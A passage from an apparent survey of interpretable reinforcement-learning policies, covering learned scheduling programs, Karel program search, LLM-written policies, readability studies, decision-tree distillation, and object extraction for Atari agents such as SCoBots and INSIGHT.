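The same three researchers chose shorter programs and more meaningful inputs for job shop scheduling. In this problem, each job is a sequence of operations, and every operation needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine handles one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "shortest processing time first". *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which learns programs that decide which of five such rules to apply next.

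The programs don't see the raw list of jobs. They test five concepts that the researchers took from earlier scheduling work and computed with hand-written code: the balance of load between machines (LD), the share of machines available (AM), the share of operations available (AO), the balance of remaining time between jobs (JD) and the balance of the shortest remaining operation times (ST). One learned program is:

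```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    least operations remaining first
else:
    shortest processing time first
```

If all five concepts are at 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program prioritizes the job with the most work left. If ST alone rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left. A planner would struggle to predict this at a glance but can check it with a calculator.

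ProRL searches for a program without a teacher or a gradient. It makes several variants of the current program by deleting part of it and regrowing that part with randomly chosen grammar rules. Bayesian optimization then tunes the weights of each variant, and the best program becomes the starting point for the next round. Program depth is limited to 4 because deeper programs, though they can represent better policies, soon become too large to read.

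The next table gives the average gap to the best known schedule for three problem sizes from a standard benchmark. The exact solver had up to an hour per problem.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO choosing rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Best neural scheduler | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
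| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

After 100 episodes and about 50 seconds, ProRL already beat the PPO agent, which had 10,000 episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. PPO has to estimate how much each earlier decision contributed, while ProRL only compares final results.

ProRL trained on each problem separately. The results therefore show that a short program can schedule a known set of jobs well after some tuning, but they don't show that the same program would work well on new jobs.

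### Searching a map of programs

Changing one word in a program can change everything it does, so program text is a very uneven space to search. Trivedi and colleagues designed LEAPS to learn a smoother space first. They generated 50,000 random Karel programs with an average length of 18 symbols and used most of them to train one network that turns a program into a list of numbers and another that turns the numbers back into a program.

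The programs `repeat 2: move` and `move; move` look different but do the same thing. So besides training the second network to reproduce the text, LEAPS rewards it when the reconstructed program takes the same actions as the original. A third network is trained to predict the program's next action from the numbers and the current state of the grid. As a result, programs that behave alike tend to have similar numbers.

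For a new task, LEAPS samples a batch of points from its learned space, turns them into programs and runs them. It then shifts the sampling toward the points that earned the most reward, and repeats. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, needs no gradient, and LEAPS uses the same space for every Karel task without retraining.

After training on 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 grids, LEAPS kept its score on 100 by 100 grids in three of the five tasks below. Networks that saw the whole grid failed on the large grids. Rajabpour and colleagues then trained a simple network that received only the agent's last action and the results of the tests built into LEAPS's programming language. Each table entry gives the average return on the small grid, then on the large one.

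| Task | LEAPS | Network, whole grid | Network, language's tests and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Leave a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Top off marked cells | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Mark the four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvest all markers | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

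Given the same inputs as LEAPS, the network matched or beat it in every comparison. An agent that sees only the neighboring cells can learn "follow the right wall", which works in a maze of any size. Much of the generalization therefore came from the five tests that people had built into the language, and a neural policy could use them just as well. Payani and Fekri's experiments with locked boxes supported the same conclusion.

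In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) treat writing a Karel program as a game. The state is the unfinished program, a move applies one grammar rule, and the reward is the return the finished program achieves. They train a decision transformer, a network that learns to continue sequences of states, actions and returns. They block any move that would break the grammar.

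The paper's method beat LEAPS on four of six Karel tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. It tried between 28 and 63 different programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. But its count excludes the 50,000 programs used to train the transformer, which presumably all had to be run first to get their returns on the task. The paper cites nothing later than 2023, so its comparison omits several years of newer methods. A second experiment used 1,297 moves by beginners to learn chess strategies as logic rules. The rules imitated those players better than random moves did, but random moves are a weak baseline.

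### Where programs still have an edge

If networks can transfer once they have the right inputs, programs should help most where a task needs a kind of computation that networks learn badly. Repetition with memory may be one such computation. In a 2020 parking task by Jeevana Priya Inala and colleagues, a car must move forward and backward several times to leave a tight space. Their policy is a state machine, a program with a few modes. In one mode the car moves forward and left. When the gap to the car in front falls to 0.30, the program switches to a mode in which the car reverses to the right.

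Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 of these state machines and 15 neural policies, then narrowed the gap between the parked cars. The neural policies' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, and the state machines' fell from 26% to 16%. Two of the state machines, but none of the neural policies, solved every test. The state machines' success rate dropped less, but it started much lower, and neither kind of policy is reliable.

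A clearer case is finding the way across a large grid with few walls. With no wall to follow, the agent has to keep track of the cells it has visited, for example in a queue. Rajabpour and colleagues trained PPO agents that used a network with memory, but the agents' average return was only 0.09 out of 1 on a 20-by-20 grid. For the program, they switched from hand-made grammars to Python written by a language model.

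### Language models as programmers

They used FunSearch, which shows a language model some of the best programs so far, runs the new versions it writes, and keeps the promising ones. The model was Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model, and each program's score was its return in the maze. After 21 rounds, the model had written breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. The program scored 1.00 on the training grid and on 100-by-100 grids.

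This is a proof of concept with a single run, compared with 30 for the neural policies, and the comparison was uneven in two ways. Breadth-first search jumps between distant cells, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge, while an agent in a real maze would have to walk between them. The algorithm also almost certainly appeared many times in the language model's training data, so the model only had to identify it as suitable for the task, whereas PPO would have had to learn it from reward. For somebody who needs a working policy, that prior knowledge is the main reason to use a language model.

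The practice has spread well beyond mazes. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language-model agents use code, describes robots and simulated agents whose policies are generated programs. The model writes a program, the system runs it, and the model revises it after errors or poor results. Some agents also save working programs in a library of skills for later tasks.

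A language model removes most of the search through syntax. Without a sketch, Verma and colleagues' method couldn't find a working driving program in 12 hours, because almost every random program is useless. A language model rarely writes random programs, and it can use the loops, lists and queues of ordinary Python without anyone adding them to a grammar. Its programs still have to be tested in the environment to find the good ones, and generating text is a poor way to tune a constant such as 48.79. It would make sense for the model to write the structure and an optimizer to set the constants, as ProRL's optimizer does for randomly generated structures.

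Giving up the small language also means giving up its grammar, which limited every policy to a few controllers joined by if statements. That limit kept programs short and made the proofs possible. A generated Python policy may run to hundreds of lines, and reading it is then as hard as reading any long program someone else wrote.

Fu and colleagues state that code doesn't replace perception. A program can process the output of a sensor or vision model, but the raw image is not code. All the programs above start from quantities that other software had already computed, such as engine speed, clear cells or the share of idle machines. A language model could write `if oxygen < 30: go_up()` for Seaquest within seconds, but other code still has to compute the value of `oxygen`. A language model can write that code too, if it knows which pixels to measure.

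## How readable these policies are and what readability costs

Policies called "interpretable" range from a cart-pole tree with a single test to a scheduling program full of weighted sums. The word can mean that a person could work out an action by hand, notice a fault, or prove that something can't go wrong, and each of these tasks sets a different limit on the policy's size.

### Simulating, finding faults and proving

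Simulating a tree means working out its action by hand, and the effort depends on the number of tests between the root and the leaf. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten comparisons per decision, so a person can simulate it even if it is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. By contrast, a small cart-pole network with four inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and two outputs needs 384 multiplications per decision.

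A reader usually has to follow more than one path through a policy to find a fault. The three-line Seaquest policy has no line for a diver to the right, and a reader has to read every line to be sure of that. The reader also has to know the game well enough to expect such a line. Nobody seems to have established how large a policy can get before readers start to miss gaps, but the limit must be lower than for simulation.

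A policy can be larger if a computer checks it than if a person has to read it. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree was small enough for a robustness check that took under three seconds per state, though few people would want to read it. To check the stronger claim that a policy never loses, Bastani and colleagues used a 31-node tree and a simple model of the game. Somebody must also state a property before a computer can prove it, whereas a reader may notice something odd that nobody thought to check. But it was a solver that found the starting positions from which the 31-node tree misses the ball.

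### What people can do with a tree

Most user studies measure simulation, which means working out what a policy would do in a given state. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a hardened tree, a decision list and a neural network. Participants traced what each policy would do in five states, then rated how understandable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them.

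The researchers made the network in this study much simpler than a real one, binarizing its weights and removing its activation functions so that people could do the sums. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The study measured ratings and times but not how many predictions were right.

*Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) measured how accurately 20 university students could work out the decisions of models that had learned scheduling from human demonstrations. The students got more answers right with decision trees than with neural networks, took less time, and rated the trees as more interpretable.

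In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) compared trees, text and programs as ways of explaining a policy to 231 participants. Participants predicted the agent's actions more accurately with a tree but preferred the text, so a high rating doesn't show that people have understood a policy. The results also depended on participants' experience with computers.

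A harder test is whether readability helps people achieve something. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) paired 50 people with software agents in Overcooked-AI, a game where two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The agents used either a decision tree or a neural network. Some participants could look at their partner's tree between rounds and change it.

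Teams that could edit their tree did better than teams with a fixed tree, but teams with a neural partner scored higher still. All the approaches did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for working together. The neural agents were also easier to train, even though the researchers had simplified the trees' task. The trees tested ready-made facts, such as what each cook was holding, and chose whole errands, such as "get an onion", instead of single steps.

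Even then, Paleja and colleagues had to give up some readability. Trees with one fixed action per leaf performed worse after training, so they gave each leaf probabilities for several actions. Training penalized leaves that spread the probability widely, but a participant who traced the tree correctly could still mispredict the partner's next action.

None of these studies tested whether people could find a fault planted in a policy. That would be the most relevant test for a developer who wants to check a policy before deployment.

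### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead measure readability by counting something, such as a tree's leaves. But Ringer and Tokic point out that people may find a larger tree with clear attributes easier to read than a smaller one, and leaf counts can't be used to compare a tree with a formula or a network.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measures of interpretability that work for any kind of policy. They distilled neural teachers from 16 environments into about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small networks. They then turned the policies into Python programs and measured each program's size in bytes and the time it took to choose actions.

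Before being measured, the programs were "unfolded" so that they spelled out every multiplication and addition. Otherwise a network would look simpler than it is, because a software library can multiply two large tables of numbers with one short, fast command. Once unfolded, a network's program grows with its number of weights.

The two measures correspond to two meanings of "simulatable" in an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. One is that a person can read the whole model in a reasonable time, and the other is that a person can step through the calculation for one input. A policy can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, a tree with 1,024 leaves is large but runs quickly, because the calculation for each state follows only one path.

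The resulting ranking broadly agreed with earlier user studies. Kohler and colleagues also found that a more readable policy doesn't necessarily earn less reward and sometimes earns more. No class of policy had the best balance between readability and reward in every environment, which is a good argument against choosing a tree by default.

These results have two limits. Running time on a processor may understate how much harder long sums are for people, who can lose their place. Also, all the policies were trained by imitation, so a class of policies that did poorly might do better if trained directly on reward.

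When a tree is used to explain a network, researchers often measure its fidelity, the share of states in which the two choose the same action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows that a policy with higher fidelity can earn a much lower return. On Lunar Lander, one tree agreed with its teacher network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the teacher's return. A logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum per action, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the teacher's return. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, a problem that VIPER's weights were meant to solve.

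### A neural network written as a tree

Lipton also warned that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) shows how to rewrite a common type of network, the ReLU network, as an oblique tree that gives exactly the same output. Each ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

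Take an invented network that receives the angle and speed of a pole and computes a force. Its first unit outputs angle + speed if that is positive. Its second outputs angle − speed − 1 if that is positive. The force is twice the first output minus the second. Each unit is either on or off, so there are four cases:

```
if angle + speed > 0:
    if angle - speed > 1:   force = angle + 3*speed + 1
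    else:                   force = 2*angle + 2*speed
else:
    if angle - speed > 1:   force = -angle + speed + 1
    else:                   force = 0
```

With an angle of 2 and a speed of 0.5, the units output 2.5 and 0.5, and the force is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The first line of the tree gives 2 + 1.5 + 1, which is also 4.5.

The method also works for networks with several layers. Once the tree has tested which units in the first layer are on, that layer's outputs are weighted sums of the original inputs. The units in the next layer add up these sums, so the tree can test those units in the same way.

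A network with n units becomes a tree with 2ⁿ paths, each containing n tests. Ten units give 1,024 paths, and 64 units give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Many of these paths may never occur in practice, and Orfanos prunes some of them, but turning a network into a tree doesn't by itself make it easier to understand.

Limiting each test to one feature doesn't guarantee readability either. In a second method, AugTree, Orfanos gives CART the outputs of the network's hidden units as extra features. Each node of the resulting tree compares a single number with a threshold, but that number may be a weighted sum of everything the agent observes.

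Programs can also be hard to read. Hu and colleagues limited their DiPRL programs to a depth of 6, and a full program of that depth has 63 conditions. On Lunar Lander, which has eight features, those conditions could contain up to 504 weights. Hardly anyone could read such a program, even though it would contain only if statements and arithmetic.

### What size limits and simple tests cost

Advocates of symbolic policies can agree that a tree with 2⁶⁴ paths is unreadable. A small tree is easier to read than a network if each test compares one named feature with a threshold. But these restrictions rule out many good policies, so we need to know how much they reduce reward.

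On some tasks, a simpler program performs almost as well. When Orfanos simplified a program for a version of Mountain Car, its average reward fell only from 92.8 to 92.2, still above the 90 that counts as solving the task. Short programs from this method were competitive with those of other program-learning methods, but longer ones beat the other methods on almost all the control tasks.

A policy's shape matters as well as its length. Decision lists did well in Silva and colleagues' user study, but the hardened list for cart-pole scored 414.4, compared with 499.5 for the hardened tree. In a small task from the strategy game StarCraft II, the soft list scored 11.3, the highest of all the agents, but it scored 0.7 after hardening, compared with 4.2 for the hardened tree.

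In other tasks, even a tree that is far too large to read earns less than its neural teacher. On half-cheetah, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree earned 5,023 points, while its teacher earned 8,898. But on Swimmer, where a simulated snake-like robot moves through a fluid, both earned 355.

Tests on single features are especially limiting when the right action depends on how several quantities combine. On Lunar Lander, where SYMPOL's trees did badly, a simplified AugTree policy using weighted sums averaged 246.8. The training methods also differ, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. However, readers of the AugTree policy have to follow those sums.

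### When a game gets easier

Robustness could make up for some of these drawbacks. A policy built from meaningful tests should keep working when irrelevant details change, while a network may have learned to depend on those details. Researchers can test this with HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games by Blüml and colleagues.

The source code of the original games isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. In one version of Pong, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving toward the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. An agent that follows the opponent instead of the ball then misses.

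Other variations remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo or shift the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy highway, one variation stops all the cars.

Most of these changes make the game easier on purpose. An agent that fails in a harder game may fail only because of the difficulty. But if an agent can no longer cross a road when nothing on it moves, it probably never learned to watch for gaps in the traffic.

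Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to check that the variations are easy. They report 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

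The neural agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, but their scores fell sharply in most variations. IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

The comparison favors people somewhat. They played the variation last, when they had more practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' policies were fixed. But these advantages don't explain why so many agents scored lower in an easier game than in the original.

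The tree-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues had the smallest overall drop in performance, losing less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops, both for these agents and for neural agents that received lists of objects. Color changes had little effect on any of them, so the robustness to color comes from the object lists rather than the tree. Rajabpour and colleagues found similar evidence in their Karel experiments.

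A small drop also doesn't guarantee a high score. IMPALA's score dropped more, but its average on the variations was still higher than that of expert human players. Someone who only wants the most points in a modified game might choose the network.

### Trees that test unnamed features

The tree for Ms. Pac-Man in *ReShap* is easy to simulate, but following it doesn't reveal whether the agent is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example, Feature 13 is 6.81, above the first test's threshold of 0.81, so the reader takes the right branch. Feature 7 is 0, below its threshold of 1.97, and Feature 11 is 11.71, below its threshold of 20.08, so the agent takes action 7.

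Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace the tree in four situations and rate how much they trusted it. Even perfect answers would mainly show that people can compare numbers. The published questions also don't seem to fit the published tree. They give values only for Features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the tree starts by comparing Feature 13 with 0.81. Qian and colleagues cut the tree to three levels for printing, but the full tree played the game and earned the reported return, which nearly matched the teacher's.

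The researchers also had a language model explain the example in terms of the game. The explanation only restated that one feature was above its threshold and two were below theirs, because nothing in the tree refers to ghosts, pellets or walls. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their features have no explicit meaning and hope to get meaningful ones from vision-language models.

On Lunar Lander, the same method starts from named physical quantities. One path in the tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast and not rotating much to one side, and a reader who knows the task can judge whether that makes sense. Renaming vertical speed "Feature 4" wouldn't change the tree's number of leaves, its speed or what can be proved about it, and people could still trace it by hand, but they could no longer tell whether the rule made sense.

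## Obtaining objects and relations from pixels

On Lunar Lander, a decision tree can test vertical speed because the simulator provides it. A camera on a real lander would provide only images, so other software would have to find the ground in them and calculate the speed. Every readable policy that acts on images needs steps like these before it can apply its first rule, and most published Atari policies skip the hardest part.

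### From the screen to an action

Take the Seaquest rule "go left if a diver is to the left". Each step between the screen and the action can go wrong in its own way:

| Step | Who usually does the work | Possible error | What the submarine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the objects | A detector, or code that reads the game's memory | The detector misses the diver | Ignores the diver |
| Track them between frames | Tracking software, or the same code | Two divers swap identities | Reacts to a sudden movement that never happened |
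| Measure attributes | The detector, or the same code | The diver's position is off by 10 pixels | Stops short of the diver |
| Compute relations | Functions written by a person | A subtraction has the wrong sign | Swims away from the diver |
| Apply the policy | The learned tree, rules or program | The rule has too little weight | Shoots instead of collecting the diver |

Someone who reads the policy can find only the last of these errors.

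Small errors also grow when a policy subtracts positions to get distances or speeds. Suppose a detector places every object with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. The difference between two objects' positions, or between one object's positions in successive frames, then has an error with a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 pixels. A ball that moves 2 pixels per frame would seem to move backward about 32% of the time. If a tree tests whether the ball is less than 3 pixels below the paddle, the test would be wrong about 24% of the time when the two are exactly level.

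### Reading the game's memory

An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, where a game has to store the positions of its objects. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that turns those bytes into a list of objects with a category, position, size and colour. Most of the Atari results on readable policies rely on this software.

To find out what each byte means, the researchers let agents play while a second program located objects by colour. They then looked for bytes that rose and fell with an object's position, and changed single bytes to see what moved on the screen. Many games need further decoding. Some store a grid point and an offset instead of a position, and Kangaroo stores the player's height partly as a category. People therefore did the perception work by hand, once for each game, and every later agent reuses the result. At the time of the paper, the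 memory method covered 44 games.

It runs about 50 times as fast as the colour-based program, and its average F1 score for detecting objects in seven games was 93.9 out of 100. A high F1 score means that a method finds most of the objects and reports few false ones. On the same games, SPACE, a network that learns to split images into objects without labels, scored 31.5, and a later version that also uses motion scored 77.3.

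A detection counts as correct if it lies within 5 pixels of where the colour-based program puts the object. In Pong, a player usually wins a point with a steep shot, which requires hitting the ball with the outer 3 pixels of a 16-pixel paddle. A detector could therefore earn a perfect score and still be too inaccurate for aiming these shots.

The game's memory also contains information that the screen doesn't show, so OCAtari can track objects while they blink or pass behind others, and can identify each one from frame to frame. Software that processes a car's camera images has to track a pedestrian who disappears behind a van without such information. It also has to cope with glare and rain, estimate distances from flat images, and react to objects that fit none of its categories. Experiments that use OCAtari measure how well a policy chooses actions when it is given the objects' positions,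 and don't test any of these abilities.

Even the game's memory lacks some information. The mazes in Ms. Pac-Man are fixed, so the object list contains the ghosts but not the walls.

### SCoBots: from object lists to a tree

Delfosse and colleagues built the Pong agents described in the first section, which they call SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), on these object lists. Each object has up to five kinds of properties: class, position, previous position, orientation and colour values. Eight hand-written functions then compute further concepts:

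- the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects
- their straight-line distance
- the point midway between them
- where one object's path will pass the other
- an object's speed
- its velocity, which includes the direction
- the name of its colour
- which objects of a class are closest to the player

Applying every function to every pair of objects produces many irrelevant concepts, so before training, a person can remove properties, functions, particular combinations of objects, or actions that have no use in the game. A neural network with two layers of 64 units then learns to play from the remaining concepts with PPO, and VIPER distills the network into a decision tree.

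The trees depend on the relation functions much more than the networks do. Without them, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the networks' scores changed noticeably only in Seaquest. A network can subtract one position from another by itself, which a tree with single-feature tests can't do.

The table shows average scores after training on 20 million frames.

| Game | SCoBots, all concepts | SCoBots, guided by a person | Neural policy from pixels | Human |
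|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

Pruning more than doubled the Seaquest score and cut training time for that game from about 25 hours to 9. It hurt performance in Boxing, possibly because the researchers removed the previous positions, which an agent needs to see how its opponent is moving. They didn't remove these in any other game. In Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents also received an extra reward, so the gain can't be credited to pruning alone.

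The neural policies in this comparison were weak. The same algorithm scored 13,297 in an older version of the Kangaroo environment with different training settings, far more than any SCoBot scored. The results support the claim that named concepts are enough to play these games competitively under the tested settings, but they don't show that SCoBots play better than neural networks in general.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

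The named concepts helped in Pong, where the tree showed that the agents were following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal. When the opponent was invisible, both the SCoBots and the neural policies dropped from about 17 points to about −20.7, the score of random play.

Removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents fixed the problem. Removing only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because a tree could still have tested the opponent's position directly. The new agents scored 17.5 in the normal game. They won by returning steep shots, which are hard to reach wherever the opponent stands.

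Deleting a concept works only if the policy can do without it. In a game where the opponent's position matters, the agent would need to keep the concept and stop misusing it. The researchers also tried a repair of this kind, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained with this reward didn't rely on the opponent either. They also learned faster early on, since a beginner agent won a point about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

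### Learning to find the objects

To imitate an imperfect detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object with 5% probability and shifted its position by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as without them in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose actions with the neural network rather than the tree. A network can learn to average out noise, which is harder for a tree because its thresholds are sharp. The simulated errors were also random, whereas a real detector may miss the same small object for many frames in a row.

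Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, gave SCoBots a real detector, a version of SPACE trained with motion. In Pong, a neural policy with two hidden layers played about as well with the detector as with perfect object lists. In Boxing, the agents did much worse, even though the detector found the boxers reliably by the usual measures. Boxing requires judging punching distance closely, so small errors in position may hurt play even when the detector finds the right objects. The researchers warn that errors can accumulate from one module to the next.

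*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, which trains the object detector and the policy together. INSIGHT first collects 10,000 frames per game from a neural agent late in its training. FastSAM, a general image segmentation model, outlines the objects, and DeAOT tracks each outline through the frames. FastSAM runs again every tenth frame to catch new objects. A smaller network then learns from these labels, without hand-drawn boxes, to predict which objects are on the screen, where they are and how big they are.

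The policy is a set of short equations that score each action by adding, multiplying, squaring and cubing the predicted coordinates. Luo and colleagues found it hard to train such equations directly from reward, so they trained them to imitate a neural policy that explored the game with PPO. Meanwhile, the perception network kept training on both its labels and the game.

The table compares INSIGHT with a neural policy of the same architecture trained without object labels. The error is the average gap between a predicted coordinate and its label, as a percentage of the screen's width or height. It covers only the objects that the equations use.

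| Game | Error, perception fixed | Error, perception trained further | INSIGHT's score | Neural policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.1% | 1.3% | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| Seaquest | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2,666 | 1,805 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3,043 | 2,737 |
| Breakout | 2.5% | 5.4% | 410 | 260 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1% | 8.1% | 1,233 | 1,185 |
| Freeway | 18.7% | 14.8% | 32.7 | 28.7 |

Training perception along with the policy reduced the error on objects that matter in all nine games tested except Breakout. The error across all objects rose slightly in most games, so the network seems to lose some accuracy on objects that don't matter. INSIGHT roughly matched the neural policies in all nine games. Its apparent leads are less certain, because each game had only three runs and some scores varied widely.

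An error of 1.3% in Pong is about 3 pixels vertically, but 14.8% in Freeway is about 31 pixels. INSIGHT still scored above the human reference of 29.6 in Freeway. This may be because the labels are wrong, since the error measures disagreement with FastSAM and DeAOT, not with the true positions. Or training on reward may have pushed other useful information into numbers that are supposed to be coordinates. In either case, a reader can't assume that a variable named after a car's position contains that position.

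FastSAM also doesn't name the objects it outlines, so someone has to work out that, say, the third pair of coordinates belongs to the player's paddle before the equations can be read. Luo and colleagues give GPT-4 the names, the equations and a description of the game, and it writes an explanation. For Pong, the explanation showed that the policy depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, the same shortcut as in SCoBots. The explanation also got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated.

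Speed is a practical reason to learn a small perception network. INSIGHT needs 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 50 for a policy that uses SPACE. Run one at a time, 10 million steps would take about 6 hours with INSIGHT and 6 days with the SPACE policy. SPACE was also too inaccurate for Pong. After 3 million steps, a neural policy that used its output scored −20.6, while one that used coordinates from Luo and colleagues' network scored 19.7.

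These experiments come closest to real driving in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where INSIGHT completed 63% of its drives after 5 million steps, compared with 49% for the neural policy. This is encouraging, but a simulated road is much tidier than a real one.

### Objects that don't fit the rules

Another way to find objects without labels is to train a network to divide an image among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and rebuild the image from them. Ideally, each slot ends up with one object. But Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, point out that slots don't automatically match the predicates a task needs. In Seaquest, one slot might hold a strip of water and another might hold two sharks. Both slots could help rebuild the screen, but `left_of(diver, player)` needs one slot for the diver, one for the player, and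 a way to tell which is which.

Their remedy, DeepObjectLog, uses known logic rules to teach the network what counts as an object. Suppose an image contains up to two digits, each 0 or 1, and the only label is their sum. For each of two slots, the network estimates how likely the slot is to hold a digit and how likely that digit is to be a 1. If these estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 for the first slot and 0.5 and 0.6 for the second, the slots hold a 1 with probabilities 0.72 and 0.30. The probability that the sum is 2 is then 0.72 × 0.30, or about 0.22. If the label is 2, training raises all four estimates, and the network learns to recognise digits that nobody has labelled individually.

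If the label is 1, either slot could hold the 1, and this image alone isn't enough to determine which. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are sometimes not enough to identify the concepts people have in mind. Their method handled new combinations and numbers of objects better than the neural and logic-based systems they compared it with. However, the tasks were image puzzles with a correct answer for every image, whereas a game provides only rewards, often long after the relevant screen.

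Pretrained detectors avoid the slot problem for familiar objects. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a classifier for ordinary photographs that crops out each detected object and computes concepts for each crop. The classifier needs no new object labels, but a person still sets the minimum and maximum box size, the minimum detection confidence, how much boxes may overlap and the maximum number of objects. If the minimum box size is too large, a distant pedestrian could be removed before any rule is applied.

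The classifier also resizes each crop before describing it and doesn't pass on the crop's position in the image. That is fine for recognising a photo with two pets, but an agent that needs to know whether one object is left of another would have to keep the box coordinates and compute the relation separately.

Extracting objects from pixels or memory remains an open problem for Atari games too, and *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fundamental challenge.

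### What a person has to write for Kangaroo

Even with perfect object lists, somebody has to supply the relations. With SCoBots, the general functions already exist, so the work for a new game is mostly choosing which of 31 items to keep (5 properties, 8 functions and 18 actions). For Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues kept the class, the current and previous positions, the horizontal and vertical distances and the velocity. They limited the agent to the two closest objects of each class and removed 10 actions. For Seaquest, they removed all eight functions, so the guided agent had no ready-made concept for "the diver is to my left" and had to work from positions.

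The extra reward that made the Kangaroo agents climb required more knowledge of the game. Its code uses the player's height and a floor spacing of 48 pixels to work out which of four floors she is on. It rewards moving right on the lowest floor, left on the next one and so on, with a smaller reward for moving up. The researchers had effectively written the route to the joey into the reward, so it is less surprising that the agents found it.

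Such code is easy to get wrong. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags. It learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

Logic rules need a valuation function for every predicate. The sample of Kangaroo rules printed in *BlendRL* uses six predicates, each of which leaves something to decide:

| Predicate | What its function has to settle |
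|---|---|
| `left_of`, `right_of` | Which points on the two objects to compare, and how gradually the truth value changes |
| `same_floor` | How far apart in height two objects on one floor can be |
| `on_ladder` | How far from the middle of the ladder the player can stand |
| `closeby` | At what distance a monkey or coconut becomes a threat |
| `nothing_around` | Which objects count, and how far away they must be |

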